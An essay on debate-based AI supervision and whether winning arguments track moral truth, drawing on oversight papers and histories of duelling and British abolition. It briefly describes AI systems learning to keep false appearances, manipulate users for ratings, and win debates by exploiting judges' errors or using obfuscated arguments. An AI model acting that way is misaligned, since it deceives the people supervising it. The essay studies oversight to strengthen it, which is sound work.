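# What debate-based AI supervision misses if moral progress does not come from argument

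## What is debate-based supervision, and what does it assume about moral questions?

Debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a weaker judge (a person or a smaller AI model) decides which side wins, and the verdict supplies the reward both systems learn from. Debate has become a main topic of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and hoped to extend it from questions of fact to questions of value. Using debate for questions of value requires the further assumption that the side that wins the argument tends to be morally right.

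Overseers need help because training requires a person or program that can tell good work from bad. A program can do this for the game of Go, and people can often judge tasks they couldn't do themselves, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or protecting a large computer network, where no single person can understand enough to judge the work. A policy's results also take years to appear. Developers therefore tend to reward something measurable that usually accompanies good work, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system trained heavily on that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

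### One debate, from question to reward

Two debaters, whom the literature calls Alice and Bob, might be asked whether a farm may keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow for them to turn around, if the crates make pork cheaper. Each then states an answer to this moral question. In the original version of debate, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but in this example Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

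The two debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. In an invented example, Alice claims that crates spare sows injuries because sows fight when kept in groups. Bob replies that they fight mainly when a farm crowds them or makes them compete for feed, and that a roomier pen would prevent both the fights and the confinement. Alice disputes his injury figures, and Bob quotes the passage that reports them in a farm trial (also invented). The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, perhaps after being told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so Alice loses whatever Bob gains. Training repeats the game many times, with copies of one model on both sides, and adjusts the model towards the play that wins. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues would train another model to predict human verdicts and have it judge most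 of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

A debate follows a single path through the full case for or against the crate, which is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies. If Alice stops arguing about injuries halfway and turns to the price of pork, she has conceded and should lose. The idea is that two strong players, each looking for the other's weakest point, will end up on the path that decides the question. That suits a question with a weakest point, but the crate question may have none and may instead require weighing many moderate considerations at once. Alice could summarize how the considerations balance and let Bob attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

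### The same question as a tree of smaller ones

Amplification pursues the same end without a contest. A person receives the hard question, puts a series of smaller questions to a model, and combines the answers. The model then trains to produce in one step the answer that the person and the model reached together. At first the model's answers are worthless and the person does all the work. Once it can copy the simplest answers, the person can build slightly harder ones out of them, the model learns those, and the process goes on. If all goes well, the model comes to approximate an enormous team of copies of that one person, each busy with a small piece. For the crate, part of the tree might look like this:

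- What does the crate do to the sow?
  - How long does she spend in it, and how often does she go lame or develop sores?
  - Does she show signs of distress that sows in group pens do not?
- What does the crate save?
  - How much does it take off the cost of pork?
  - Does the difference go to the farmer, the shop or the buyer?
- Could the farm get most of that saving in some other way?
- How much suffering may a farm cause for a saving of that size?

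Most of these branches end in questions that somebody could answer by counting or looking something up. The question of how much suffering a saving can justify does not, and however finely the person splits it, some piece will still require a value judgment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in their own example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where combining the answers means deciding how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. They hope that the model will learn these value judgments along with everything else. Where no outside measure of quality exists, they write, the decomposition can serve "to define the task". Taken strictly, this means that amplification gives the result of one person's way of dividing and weighing the question about the crate, at a length that no person could manage alone, rather than an estimate of the right answer. Their experiments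 did not test moral questions. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person.

Irving and colleagues regard debate and amplification as nearly equivalent, with one practical difference. In amplification the person must think of the right subquestion, whereas in debate an opponent who wants to win has a reason to raise it. A judge who would never have asked about a sow's distress may therefore hear about it from Bob.

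Consultancy, the usual comparison condition in debate experiments, is another related method, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which treats debate as a way of labelling rewards, discusses it alongside self-critique, in which a model writes criticisms of an answer to help the person assessing it. All these are argument-judging schemes, meaning that the training signal depends on how a judge rates reasons given in text. Amplification is also one whenever the person combining the answers has to weigh them as reasons, as in the crate example.

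### What complexity theory promises

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle only problems that are quick to solve. If an AI may hand over a proof, the judge can also settle problems whose proofs are quick to check. A second AI that attacks the proof extends the range further, and so does each added reply. Irving and colleagues write the outcome of a debate about a question q as

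∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement (x₂), and so on, until the judge rules in her favor using the quick test H. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it takes.

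Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle hard questions. Alice states how many primes lie below a trillion and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then divides that half again. After about forty divisions they are arguing over one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge needs to read in games like this. Alice writes down an entire computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation of a million elementary steps, their bound on what the judge must read is about 23 bits.

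The result assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is slow but never mistaken about the small step that comes up for decision. It also assumes that there is a definite answer to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a fixed function, known to the debaters and the judge, that gives every input its correct yes or no. Irving and colleagues call the link to human judges an analogy, and to extend the result to people they rely on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lie gives the opponent a winning reply, so honesty is the best policy. Otherwise, training will favor judge hacking, which is learning to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether the assumption holds in a given setting.

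The assumption soon ran into trouble even for factual questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the main obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which a dishonest debater can produce quickly but an equally able opponent cannot refute in a reasonable time. The paper's remedy is to penalize fragile arguments. Suppose a claim stands if most published studies support it, and Alice asserts that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her with a single random check. If she asserts that 50 out of 99 do, one error would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that her case is that fragile.

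This repairs the middle of the argument but assumes that the human judgments at the bottom are correct. Like the earlier theory, Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle that answers each bottom-level question, and they define the correct answer as whatever the oracle returns. If the people consulted think that a pig's distress counts for nothing, then within the model they are right. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which drops the second debater, does allow for human error. Its result should hold despite a few wrong answers, and one can ask several people and take the majority answer. That guards against occasional mistakes, but hardly against one that everyone consulted would make.

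*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether debaters who do not initially know the judge's standard can learn the right answers from verdicts, a question earlier theory had mostly not addressed. The paper assumes that our true preferences form a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. Even then, the debaters may never find a winning strategy that exists. In one constructed case, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Learning is also sensitive to the judge's errors. For some problems on which the best learner would make d mistakes under a faultless judge, k wrong verdicts raise that number to the order of k times d. The debaters see only the verdicts, not the true answers, so they cannot tell which verdicts to disregard, and on a moral question their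 supervisors could not tell either.

### When there is no answer key

Almost all experiments on debate use questions with known answers, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) admits only topics that have them. Without a known answer, there is no way to count a judge's errors. The usual design, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains it, tests whether a debate can make a judge who has not read a story as accurate as someone who has. If it can, there is some reason to hope that debate would also help experts judge more accurately than they could on their own. The crate question has no equivalent of the person who has read the story. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues (2025) did stage debates on subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters have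 a correct answer to consult, but they measured how persuasive the debaters were when arguing for or against their prior beliefs.

The lack of an answer key also makes refutation harder. When Alice misreports injury rates, Bob can quote the trial. But if she relies on the premise that animal suffering never outweighs human income, and the judge already believes it, Bob can't point to a smaller step that the judge will check and find false. He can still appeal to consistency, by arguing that the judge would condemn a neighbor who kept a dog the way these pigs are kept, and that a pig suffers no less. Much moral argument works this way, so debate can be of real use on moral questions. But the judge can become consistent either by caring more about pigs or by caring less about dogs, and the rules of the game don't favor either.

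Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, asking "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They also cite belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and list experiments on value judgments as future work. They suggest that once the judge passes some threshold of competence, the quality of the answers depends only on the debaters. Researchers can test whether a judge has reached that threshold when they have an answer key, but for a moral question they would first have to say what the judge is supposed to be competent at.

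### Three readings of moral correctness

Moral correctness here means being right by whatever standard moral claims answer to, which leaves open whether there are moral facts. Let a be the chance that the judge finds against the crate if it is wrong, and b the chance that the judge finds against it if it is permissible. A verdict against the crate multiplies the odds that it is wrong by a/b. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, even odds become 8 to 3. If a and b are equal, the verdict carries no information, however good the debate, and if b is larger, the verdict is evidence that the crate is permissible. The choice of standard matters because the readings differ over what it is for the crate to be wrong, and so over whether anyone could estimate a and b.

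Moral correctness may be independent of what people think, so that the crate could be wrong even if everyone who ever considered it approved. If so, a verdict is evidence only to the extent that it varies with what is actually right, as a thermometer reading varies with temperature. Debate can weed out false statistics and contradictions, which presumably reduces moral errors. But if the deciding premise is one the judge absorbed in childhood, a and b may be close together, and there is no independent measure to check the verdict against.

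Debate seems to fit moral questions better if the correct answer is the one the judge would endorse after ideal reflection, with full information and unlimited patience. Hearing both sides involves a little of that reflection, and the verdict is a forecast of where more would lead. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* nevertheless rejects the idea that we could settle questions of value by asking a truthful AI what to do. Training the AI to answer well would require feedback from the judge's ideal self, who does not exist, a problem the speaker calls the idealization gap. A judge whom a clever debater has manipulated may also feel wiser afterwards, just like one who has learned something. At best, the verdict is evidence about this judge, since another might reflect just as carefully and reach a different conclusion.

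On another view, a moral answer is correct if a community could accept it as terms for living together. One judge's verdict is then about as much evidence as one reply to a survey. Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a remedy for bias, and on this view more judges would also give better evidence of what the standard requires. Still, what people could accept as a common rule may differ from what each of them would favor after reading a transcript. The crate example raises another problem, because the sows are the ones confined but cannot accept or refuse anything. Either someone speaks for them or the standard leaves them out.

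Some philosophers and historians think that the great moral advances seldom came from winning arguments. If they are right, a developer who holds any of these views has less reason to expect better arguments to bring better verdicts. Kwame Anthony Appiah, for example, holds that the case against duelling was familiar long before duelling ended, and that it ended because gentlemen changed their view of what was honorable. Others give more credit to protest, to new identities, or to shifts in what people expected of one another. The old arguments may have been sound all along without persuading the people who heard them. This is a problem for anyone who trains AI systems on verdicts, because a system rewarded by eighteenth-century gentlemen might well have learned to defend duelling.

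## How much moral change has come from argument?

Appiah's account of duelling comes from *The Honor Code* (2010), a book about how societies give up long-accepted practices. He also studied footbinding in China and slavery in the British Empire, and found that there too critics had made the moral case many times before the practice ended. He writes, in a passage Troy Jollimore quotes in BN Review, that new moral arguments had not "bowled over" anybody. Appiah thinks each practice ended because it came to seem dishonorable.

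Appiah told Big Think in 2010 that honor is an entitlement to respect under some code. Bernie Madoff, the American fraudster, won respect by giving charities money he didn't have, but he wasn't entitled to that respect. A code of honor can require good or terrible conduct, and it has power only over people who accept it. In *The Life of Honor*, a lecture on the same three cases, Appiah (2012) explains that contempt moves us because we have failed to meet our own standard.

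### How the duel ended

The Council of Trent condemned duelling in 1563, and Francis Bacon, as attorney general, prosecuted a duelling case and published his argument in 1614. Enlightenment critics added that duels were irrational, because the outcome did not depend on who was in the wrong. Appiah thinks Voltaire was repeating a truism when he remarked that reason, religion and law all forbade duelling. Yet British gentlemen fought duels for about three centuries, and more often around 1800, as officers brought the army's sense of honor home from the wars with France.

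VPM's *An Awkward Encounter* (2010), an extract from the book, describes one of these duels. In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, faced the Earl of Winchilsea on Battersea Fields in London. Winchilsea, who opposed lifting the legal burdens on Catholics, had accused the duke in print and refused to apologize. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air. The earl's second, Lord Falmouth, announced that Winchilsea felt free to make amends now that the duke had fired at him, and took a written apology out of his pocket. Falmouth added that he had always thought Winchilsea completely in the wrong.

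So the apology had been written before anyone fired, and the earl's own second agreed with the duke. Further argument about the accusation would have been beside the point. Winchilsea presumably couldn't hand over the paper first because he would have seemed afraid of the pistol. The historian David Brion Davis points out in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books that killing the earl would have meant a trial before the House of Lords and the end of Wellington's time in the cabinet. The duke was also disinclined to duel, but he fought because a gentleman who let the insult pass would have lost his honor.

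Duelling marked a man as a gentleman partly because it was illegal and only gentlemen could get away with it, so it would lose its value once other people took it up. Bacon had predicted that men of birth would abandon the duel when barbers and butchers adopted it. In the early nineteenth century merchants and professional men began to duel. Richard Cobden, a Liberal politician, recalled in 1859 that duelling became infamous among the upper classes after some drapers' assistants tried it one Sunday morning. Meanwhile power was passing from the aristocracy to businessmen and officials, many of whom regarded the duel as another aristocratic pretension. By the 1850s a gentleman would lose his honor by duelling, though he had once needed to duel to keep it. In 1852 two members of parliament fought what people often call the last duel in England. They and their seconds had to share the only cab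 at the station, and *The Times* made fun of them.

The law seems to have done less. The Victorian Web's *Duelling in the nineteenth century* attributes the decline more to public pressure than to the threat of prosecution. But Appiah's own account gives argument a larger possible role than his conclusion does. Many of those who rose as the aristocracy declined were evangelical Protestants, who already thought duelling ungodly. Duelling could end without changing their minds, once their opinion counted. Davis accordingly thinks the change in social class gave new force to the old moral and legal objections. On that reading, argument had persuaded one part of society long before, and honor finally spread that group's view to the rest.

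### Why abolition came when it did

In 1787 reformers founded a society to abolish the British slave trade. The House of Lords blocked a bill in 1792, Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it emancipated some 800,000 people in the colonies, though most of them had to work unpaid for another four years. Davis identifies three ways honor figures in Appiah's account. Britain and its rebellious American colonies each used slavery to accuse the other of hypocrisy, which put national honor at stake. Industrial cities competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petition. Some 1.5 million Britons signed petitions in the last months of the campaign. And British working people came to feel that slavery insulted labor, because it associated manual work with a class of people without honor. Appiah says in his lecture that the workers were defending their own honor and not the dignity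 of the slave.

In a review of *The Honor Code*, the political theorist Sharon Krause (2011) objects that much of this looks like plain concern for reputation. She argues that a person of honor also wants the self-respect that comes from living up to a code, and that without it only the wish to look good remains. Appiah's later lecture partly answers her. In it he says the old moral arguments "were not irrelevant", because honor needs a standard and that standard can be a moral one. The Chinese reformer who felt shamed by foreign contempt for footbinding agreed with the foreigners that it was cruel. If this is right, argument can help set the standards that people later feel ashamed of failing to meet.

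The claim that everyone already knew the arguments is also much weaker for slavery than for duelling. Davis, a historian of slavery, points out that for millennia people around the world accepted it with hardly any protest. Aristotle and Aquinas thought it a necessary part of an imperfect world, and John Locke defended it in the Americas. Even the Quakers, who were later central to the antislavery movement, did not resolve to give up slaveholding and slave trading until 1758–1761. Large numbers of Britons first met antislavery arguments in the late eighteenth century, not long before they began to organize, so the arguments can't be dismissed on the grounds that people had long known them.

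In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of British abolitionism, Christopher Leslie Brown gives a different reason why conviction alone explains so little. He thinks anyone who reflected on slavery could see that it was wrong, and that many people did. They were horrified when they learned about the slave trade but did nothing, much as people today may think it cruel to kill animals for food and still eat meat. Brown therefore tries to explain why anyone acted, and why they did so in the late 1780s, when the trade was flourishing.

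His answer is that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue. Until then, almost everyone in the empire except the enslaved had benefited from slavery, and few had a reason to bring it up. Once Britain and the colonies had fallen out, American patriots could blame British slave merchants, and the British could blame American planters. These accusations make sense only if both sides already thought slavery was shameful, so the quarrel gave people a political use for a belief they already held.

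They then joined the cause for reasons of their own. Quakers had first withdrawn from slavery to reaffirm what it meant to be a Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think this made Clarkson insincere. He says every abolitionist, with the possible exception of the Quaker Anthony Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them as ending slavery.

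Brown now gives new ideas more credit than he did when he wrote the book. Defenders of slavery had claimed that the enslaved were captives from a just war and that slavery was a merciful alternative to killing them. In the second half of the eighteenth century, critics exposed this as a convenient fiction. A debate could be a good way to expose such a claim. If Alice offered the just-war defense, Bob could ask her to show that the people on a particular ship had been captured in such a war. Brown also stresses that people gained a new respect for strong feeling, and that campaigners worked to make visible what everybody knew but preferred not to think about.

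Economic explanations have had mixed success. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because the Caribbean colonies were in decline and slavery was incompatible with the new laissez-faire capitalism. According to Davis, later historians completely undermined this view by showing that the slave system was still expanding when Britain outlawed the trade. One of them, Seymour Drescher, compared abolition to economic suicide for an important part of the economy. But a practice can be profitable overall and still obstruct the class that is gaining power. In *Analysing honour*, a Marxist review of Appiah's book, Harvey (2011) argues that the moral revolutions Appiah describes happened because social revolutions were happening at the same time. He also criticizes Appiah for leaving out the Caribbean slave revolts, especially the Haitian revolt of 1791,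 and the fear they spread among slaveholders. This omission is serious because revolts make it harder and more dangerous to keep people enslaved, whatever anyone believes about the justice of slavery.

Davis concludes that the fall of Williams's theory left a gap in our understanding of why Britain acted, and that honor fills part of it. That seems fair. Honor helps explain why ordinary people signed petitions, but it explains less about where the cause came from or why it succeeded in Parliament.

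### Three kinds of reasoning

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Joshua May think that Appiah and others who play down argument have too narrow an idea of it. They describe moral reasoning as partly unconscious, mostly social and often very slow. Their main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for picketing soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. She left in 2012 after years of arguing with people on Twitter, some of whom became friends. She says their kindness made her willing to listen, but that without their arguments she might never have changed her mind.

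If arguments can take years to work, a long delay before a practice ends does not prove that they had no effect. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, likewise suggests that a moral revolution may develop slowly even if behavior changes suddenly. But dueling continued for almost three hundred years after the Council of Trent condemned it. Unless Kumar and May can say how long a delay would show that arguments had failed, their reply could be used to dismiss any historical evidence against the influence of argument.

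They distinguish three forms of moral reasoning. One is principle reasoning, in which a person applies a general rule to a case or revises the rule because of a case. In one experiment, people who agreed that one should do whatever saves the most lives became less sure after reading about a man killed so that his organs could save five patients.

Several laboratories have tested whether such reasoning can also get people to donate money. Researchers randomly assigned some participants to read a philosophical argument for donating to charities that effectively help the global poor, and others to read nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. In some experiments, another group read about a real child a charity had helped. Everyone then said how much of a bonus they would donate if they were among the few drawn to receive one. As Kumar and May report, Lindauer and colleagues (2020) and Buckland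 and colleagues (2021) found that participants who read an argument pledged slightly more than those who didn't. Other researchers also found slightly higher donations, especially when the arguments were as engaging as stories.

Participants were randomly assigned their reading, so the text itself must have made the difference. But pledging part of a bonus one will probably never receive is much easier than giving up a practice one's whole class regards as normal. Most participants presumably already thought that helping poor people was good, so the arguments may have strengthened a motive without changing a moral belief.

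Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a study closer to ordinary life, which tracked the meals students bought. They randomly assigned college students in an ethics class to study an argument either for vegetarianism or for charitable giving. The vegetarian argument was that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and that eating meat from factory farms violates this principle. The researchers paid the students in vouchers for the campus dining hall and tracked what they bought. In the following weeks, the students who had studied the vegetarian argument bought slightly more meatless meals than the others. No experimenter was present when they bought lunch, so they probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. Kumar and May call the effect small but remarkable, and cite a replication from 2023.

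Consistency reasoning, the second form, means treating like cases alike, as when Bob asks the judge why a pig should matter less than a dog. Kumar and May think it helped change attitudes towards gay people. Many straight people learned that a friend or relative they admired was gay, and inferred that nothing was wrong with gay strangers either. Measured anti-gay bias fell by a third in about a decade.

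The third form, social proof, is taking what other people do as evidence of what one should do. In one study, customers queuing at a Stanford café read either that 30% of Americans try to eat less meat or that 30% are starting to. Those who read about the trend ordered slightly more meatless meals. Kumar and May argue that a trend is evidence, for example that a meatless diet is feasible. They admit it is often unclear whether people treat the behavior of others as evidence or merely want to fit in.

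This third category makes part of the dispute with Appiah a matter of definition. A gentleman who stopped duelling because other respectable men had stopped was responding to honor in Appiah's terms, but in Kumar and May's terms he may have been reasoning. *A Better Ape* (2022), which Kumar wrote with Richmond Campbell, separates the influence of prestigious figures from the rational kind of moral progress, whereas Kumar and May list learning from prestigious people under social proof. The book's narrower definition is more useful for judging debate, because a debate rewards reasons given in text. Kumar and May also hold that people's actions, especially those that involve personal sacrifice, are often better evidence of their convictions than their words.

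They argue similarly against the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who holds that moral argument could help to end slavery only once wage labor offered an alternative. They reply that finding an alternative is part of reasoning, because it removes an objection. This is plausible, and a good debater would mention the alternative, but someone has to build it first.

Even if Kumar and May are right about all three forms, their account gives debate less support than one might expect. They think arguments work best over a long time, between people who trust and respect each other, but a judge in a debate must decide from a single exchange between rivals.

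### A few reasoners or many?

Much of this evidence looks weaker in light of Rehren and Blunden (2024). *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* examines what it would take to show that reasoning causes moral progress, and distinguishes direct from indirect causes. Reasoning is a direct cause if so many people reason their way to a better view that society changes as a result. It is an indirect cause if only a few people do so and their view then spreads by other means, such as prestige, legal pressure or conformity. Most defenders of reasoning claim it is a direct cause, and the paper examines only that claim, with Kumar and Campbell's book as its main example.

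Kumar and Campbell argue that once people have more accurate beliefs about the world and one another, consistency reasoning tends to make them more inclusive and egalitarian. Their evidence that such reasoning changes minds at all comes from three papers about the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one, participants used a seven-point scale, from extremely good to extremely bad, to rate two ways of saving five people at the cost of one life, such as pushing a man to his death and diverting a runaway trolley towards him. Participants who read the pushing case first rated the trolley case about half a point worse on average. Kumar and Campbell infer that these participants saw no relevant difference between the cases and made their judgments consistent.

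Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for the effect, some with experimental support, while Kumar and Campbell offer no evidence for theirs. Half a point is also less than a tenth of the scale, whereas a defender of slavery had to go from thinking it just to thinking it unjust. Rehren's 2022 review covered experiments on reflection in general, and in most of them, encouraging people to reflect or making it harder had no significant effect on their moral judgments. Almost 80% of the studies in the review used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, from which we may learn little about prejudice or equality.

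Small effects could still add up if people reasoned about a question often and each change lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that shows either. The study of students' meals, which they do not discuss, is some evidence that a change can last, since the students bought different food for weeks. But it did not test whether a second or third argument would have changed their choices further.

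The historical argument has a different problem, which the case of gay rights illustrates. Suppose that people learned more about gay people and became less hostile to them over the same decades.

- The people who learned more may not be the ones whose attitudes improved.
- Attitudes may have improved first, so that people became readier to make gay friends and learn from them.
- Education, greater prosperity or social pressure may have caused both changes.
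- Even if personal contact did change attitudes, it may not have done so through reasoning. Psychologists who study contact between groups find that it works mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by adding knowledge.

To rule these possibilities out, researchers would need repeated measurements of what the same people believed, how they reasoned and what else was happening to them. Rehren and Blunden know of no such data for any past case. They conclude that "we have no idea" whether moral reasoning is a direct cause of moral progress, though they say it may be. They also ask how large a share of the change defenders of moral reasoning mean to attribute to it. If reasoning was the main cause of a tenth of the decline in homophobia, that might count as important, but half a percent probably would not.

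Even the experiments on giving don't settle how arguments work. Kumar and May cite research that May did with Schwitzgebel and McVey as evidence that moral arguments can raise donations. Rehren and Blunden cite the same research for the view that when arguments succeed, they do so mostly by some means other than making people reason. Both could be right, which would be awkward for debate because its supporters want the judge to choose the better reasons and not just the more moving text.

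Appiah's account would also do poorly by these standards. Nobody surveyed British gentlemen in 1820, and again in 1850, about what they would be ashamed of, and Davis says we have no way of obtaining empirical evidence of what moved the leading abolitionists. The history of the duel supports a more limited claim, that a practice can survive for centuries after a good argument against it has become common knowledge. It doesn't show that the argument against duelling was unnecessary. Perhaps people could laugh at the last duellists only because they already thought duelling wrong, though they might have laughed at anything that drapers' assistants had taken up.

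Abolition looks more like a case of indirect causation. A small number of people became convinced that Britain had to act, petitions and national pride brought in many more, and Parliament passed the law. Britain then pressed other governments to end their own slave trades, by diplomacy or force. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power, so in much of the world the change did not depend on most people being convinced. It is uncertain whether even the first few reasoned their way to their view, because Quaker identity and Clarkson's ambition had much to do with it.

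Debate needs only the first part of that process. A developer wants a judge, or a panel of judges, to recognize the better moral case, and does not need them to persuade a nation. When good arguments fail to change a society, this is therefore weaker evidence against debate than it first appears, because people may have judged the arguments correctly and carried on as before. Evidence that people still preferred the worse side after giving both a fair hearing would count directly against debate.

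## Would the right side of a past moral question have won a debate at the time?

The cause of a moral change is separate from its justification. Gentlemen may have given up duelling because drapers' assistants took it up, but if duelling was wrong, it was for reasons critics had given long before, such as that a pistol shot can't show who is right in a quarrel. A sound argument can have no effect for centuries, and a bad one can be influential, as the just-war defense of slavery was if it helped slaveholders feel at ease. For debate, it therefore matters whether good arguments were available before the change and whether a judge of the time would have recognized them.

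Appiah's point that the arguments were already familiar can count for or against debate. If he is right that good arguments existed, a competent judge could have condemned duelling in 1614, when Bacon published his case against it, without waiting until the 1850s. But if people heard those arguments and were unmoved, the problem is the judge, and cleverer debaters may not help.

Some Londoners in the 1780s did not accept that duelling was always wrong. Andrew's *London debates* (1994), a collection of newspaper notices about the city's debating societies, records that in October 1788 an audience decided that a man may fight a duel with the seducer of his daughter or sister. Ten months later, an audience at another society decided that a brother may not punish his sister's seducer with death. Perhaps Londoners objected to such killings but made an exception for those that followed the rules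 of honor. If so, their judgment was at fault as well as their conduct. Duelling would fit the hopeful reading better if everyone had accepted the case against it as a truism, because a gentleman might then have given the right verdict in an evening debate and still fought a duel the next morning.

Slavery fits neither reading as neatly. Few Britons had heard the case against it before the late eighteenth century, so for most of history hardly any potential judges were in a position to reject that case. Debaters in 1700 would have had to devise much of it themselves. A capable AI system could presumably do that, but the judge would still have had to accept the case.

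When we call one side of these old questions right, we rely on what nearly everyone thinks now, and present opinion is a product of the changes under discussion. Few people will object to this in the case of the slave trade, but it is less certain which side was right on other questions that Londoners voted on, such as whether any crime but murder deserves death.

### The same arguments before two judges

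Suppose a judge hears the case against the slave trade and the reply from the trade's defenders, and thinks what they have heard is four times as likely if the trade is wrong as if it is permissible. The judge's odds that the trade is wrong are then four times what they were before the debate.

A judge who starts at 1 to 9, a 10% chance that the trade is wrong, ends at 4 to 9, or about 31%. The right side loses. A judge who starts at 1 to 2 ends at 4 to 2, or about 67%, and the right side wins. Both judges heard the same words and gave them the same weight. (These are the judge's own odds, not those of a supervisor who reads the verdict and wonders how far to trust it.)

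Argument and other causes could therefore both have changed people's minds. Perhaps the quarrel with America, or the wish to defend the nation's honor, moved many people from odds of 1 to 9 that the slave trade was wrong to odds of 1 to 2. They would still have thought the trade probably permissible, but the old arguments would then have been enough to persuade them otherwise. A historian who looked only at people's verdicts would wrongly conclude that the arguments had no effect in one generation and were the sole cause of the change in the next.

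The losing debater raised the first judge's confidence that the trade was wrong from 10% to 31%. If the reward is based on the verdict, this debater gets the same reward as one who had no effect on the judge, and training pushes both copies of the model towards the other side's case.

Prejudice can also affect how much weight a judge gives to what they hear. A judge who distrusts African witnesses might treat a case worth 4 to 1 as worth only 2 to 1. Even starting from odds of 1 to 2, that judge would get no further than 1 to 1.

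### When more argument helps

How much a longer debate would help depends on what went wrong in the short one. Kovařík and Carey studied this with a deliberately simple model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). They represent the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a question as something that can be calculated from those features. In each round, each debater reveals the value of one feature. The judge can check a disputed value, so debaters gain nothing by lying. After N rounds the judge forms an estimate, and a debater does better the closer their answer is to that estimate and the further away their opponent's is.

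If the true answer depends on no more than N features, the debate favors the truth, because either debater could reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows. This happens with some kinds of question in particular, and it's easy to find their counterparts in an argument about the slave trade:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. If abolition is affordable only if shipping, sugar, the ports and the public revenue would all survive it, its supporters must establish every one of these. Their opponent only has to avoid helping and wait for time to run out.
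- Some debates are unstable, because each new fact reverses the judge's opinion and the last speaker wins.
- Some invite distraction. A debater can raise an unlikely problem that takes a whole turn to explain away, then raise another.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of the speakers would make a large difference to the debaters' rewards. If it would, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The managers of one London debating society had a similar problem with speaking order in February 1791. Andrew records that their audience had spent sixteen evenings on the question of which of several doctrines of salvation best agreed with reason and scripture. A party of Calvinists then filled the hall early, spoke one after another until the man entitled to close the debate had no time to reply, and loudly demanded a vote. At the next meeting, the managers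 limited most speeches to ten minutes and did not allow two speakers with the same opinion to speak in a row. The audience rejected the Calvinists' view and decided for universal salvation.

Better rules and more time can thus repair a debate in which the judge hasn't heard enough. They do less for a judge who began in the wrong place. In a version of the model where each argument is independent evidence, Kovařík and Carey write the judge's final belief as

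final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against

where each side presents its N strongest arguments. This is the calculation from the slave-trade example, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition. The model also shows what the debaters would learn to answer if they could state a probability. Each does best by naming the belief the judge will end with, so before the judge who starts at 1 to 9, both would answer 31%.

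Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge's starting odds are correct and leave biased ones to future work. Under their formula, if a judge should have started at 1 to 2 but started at 1 to 9, their odds would remain too low by a factor of 4.5 after any number of arguments. Enough evidence can make this error unimportant. With three independent arguments, each worth 4 to 1, even this judge would reach 64 to 9, or about 88%.

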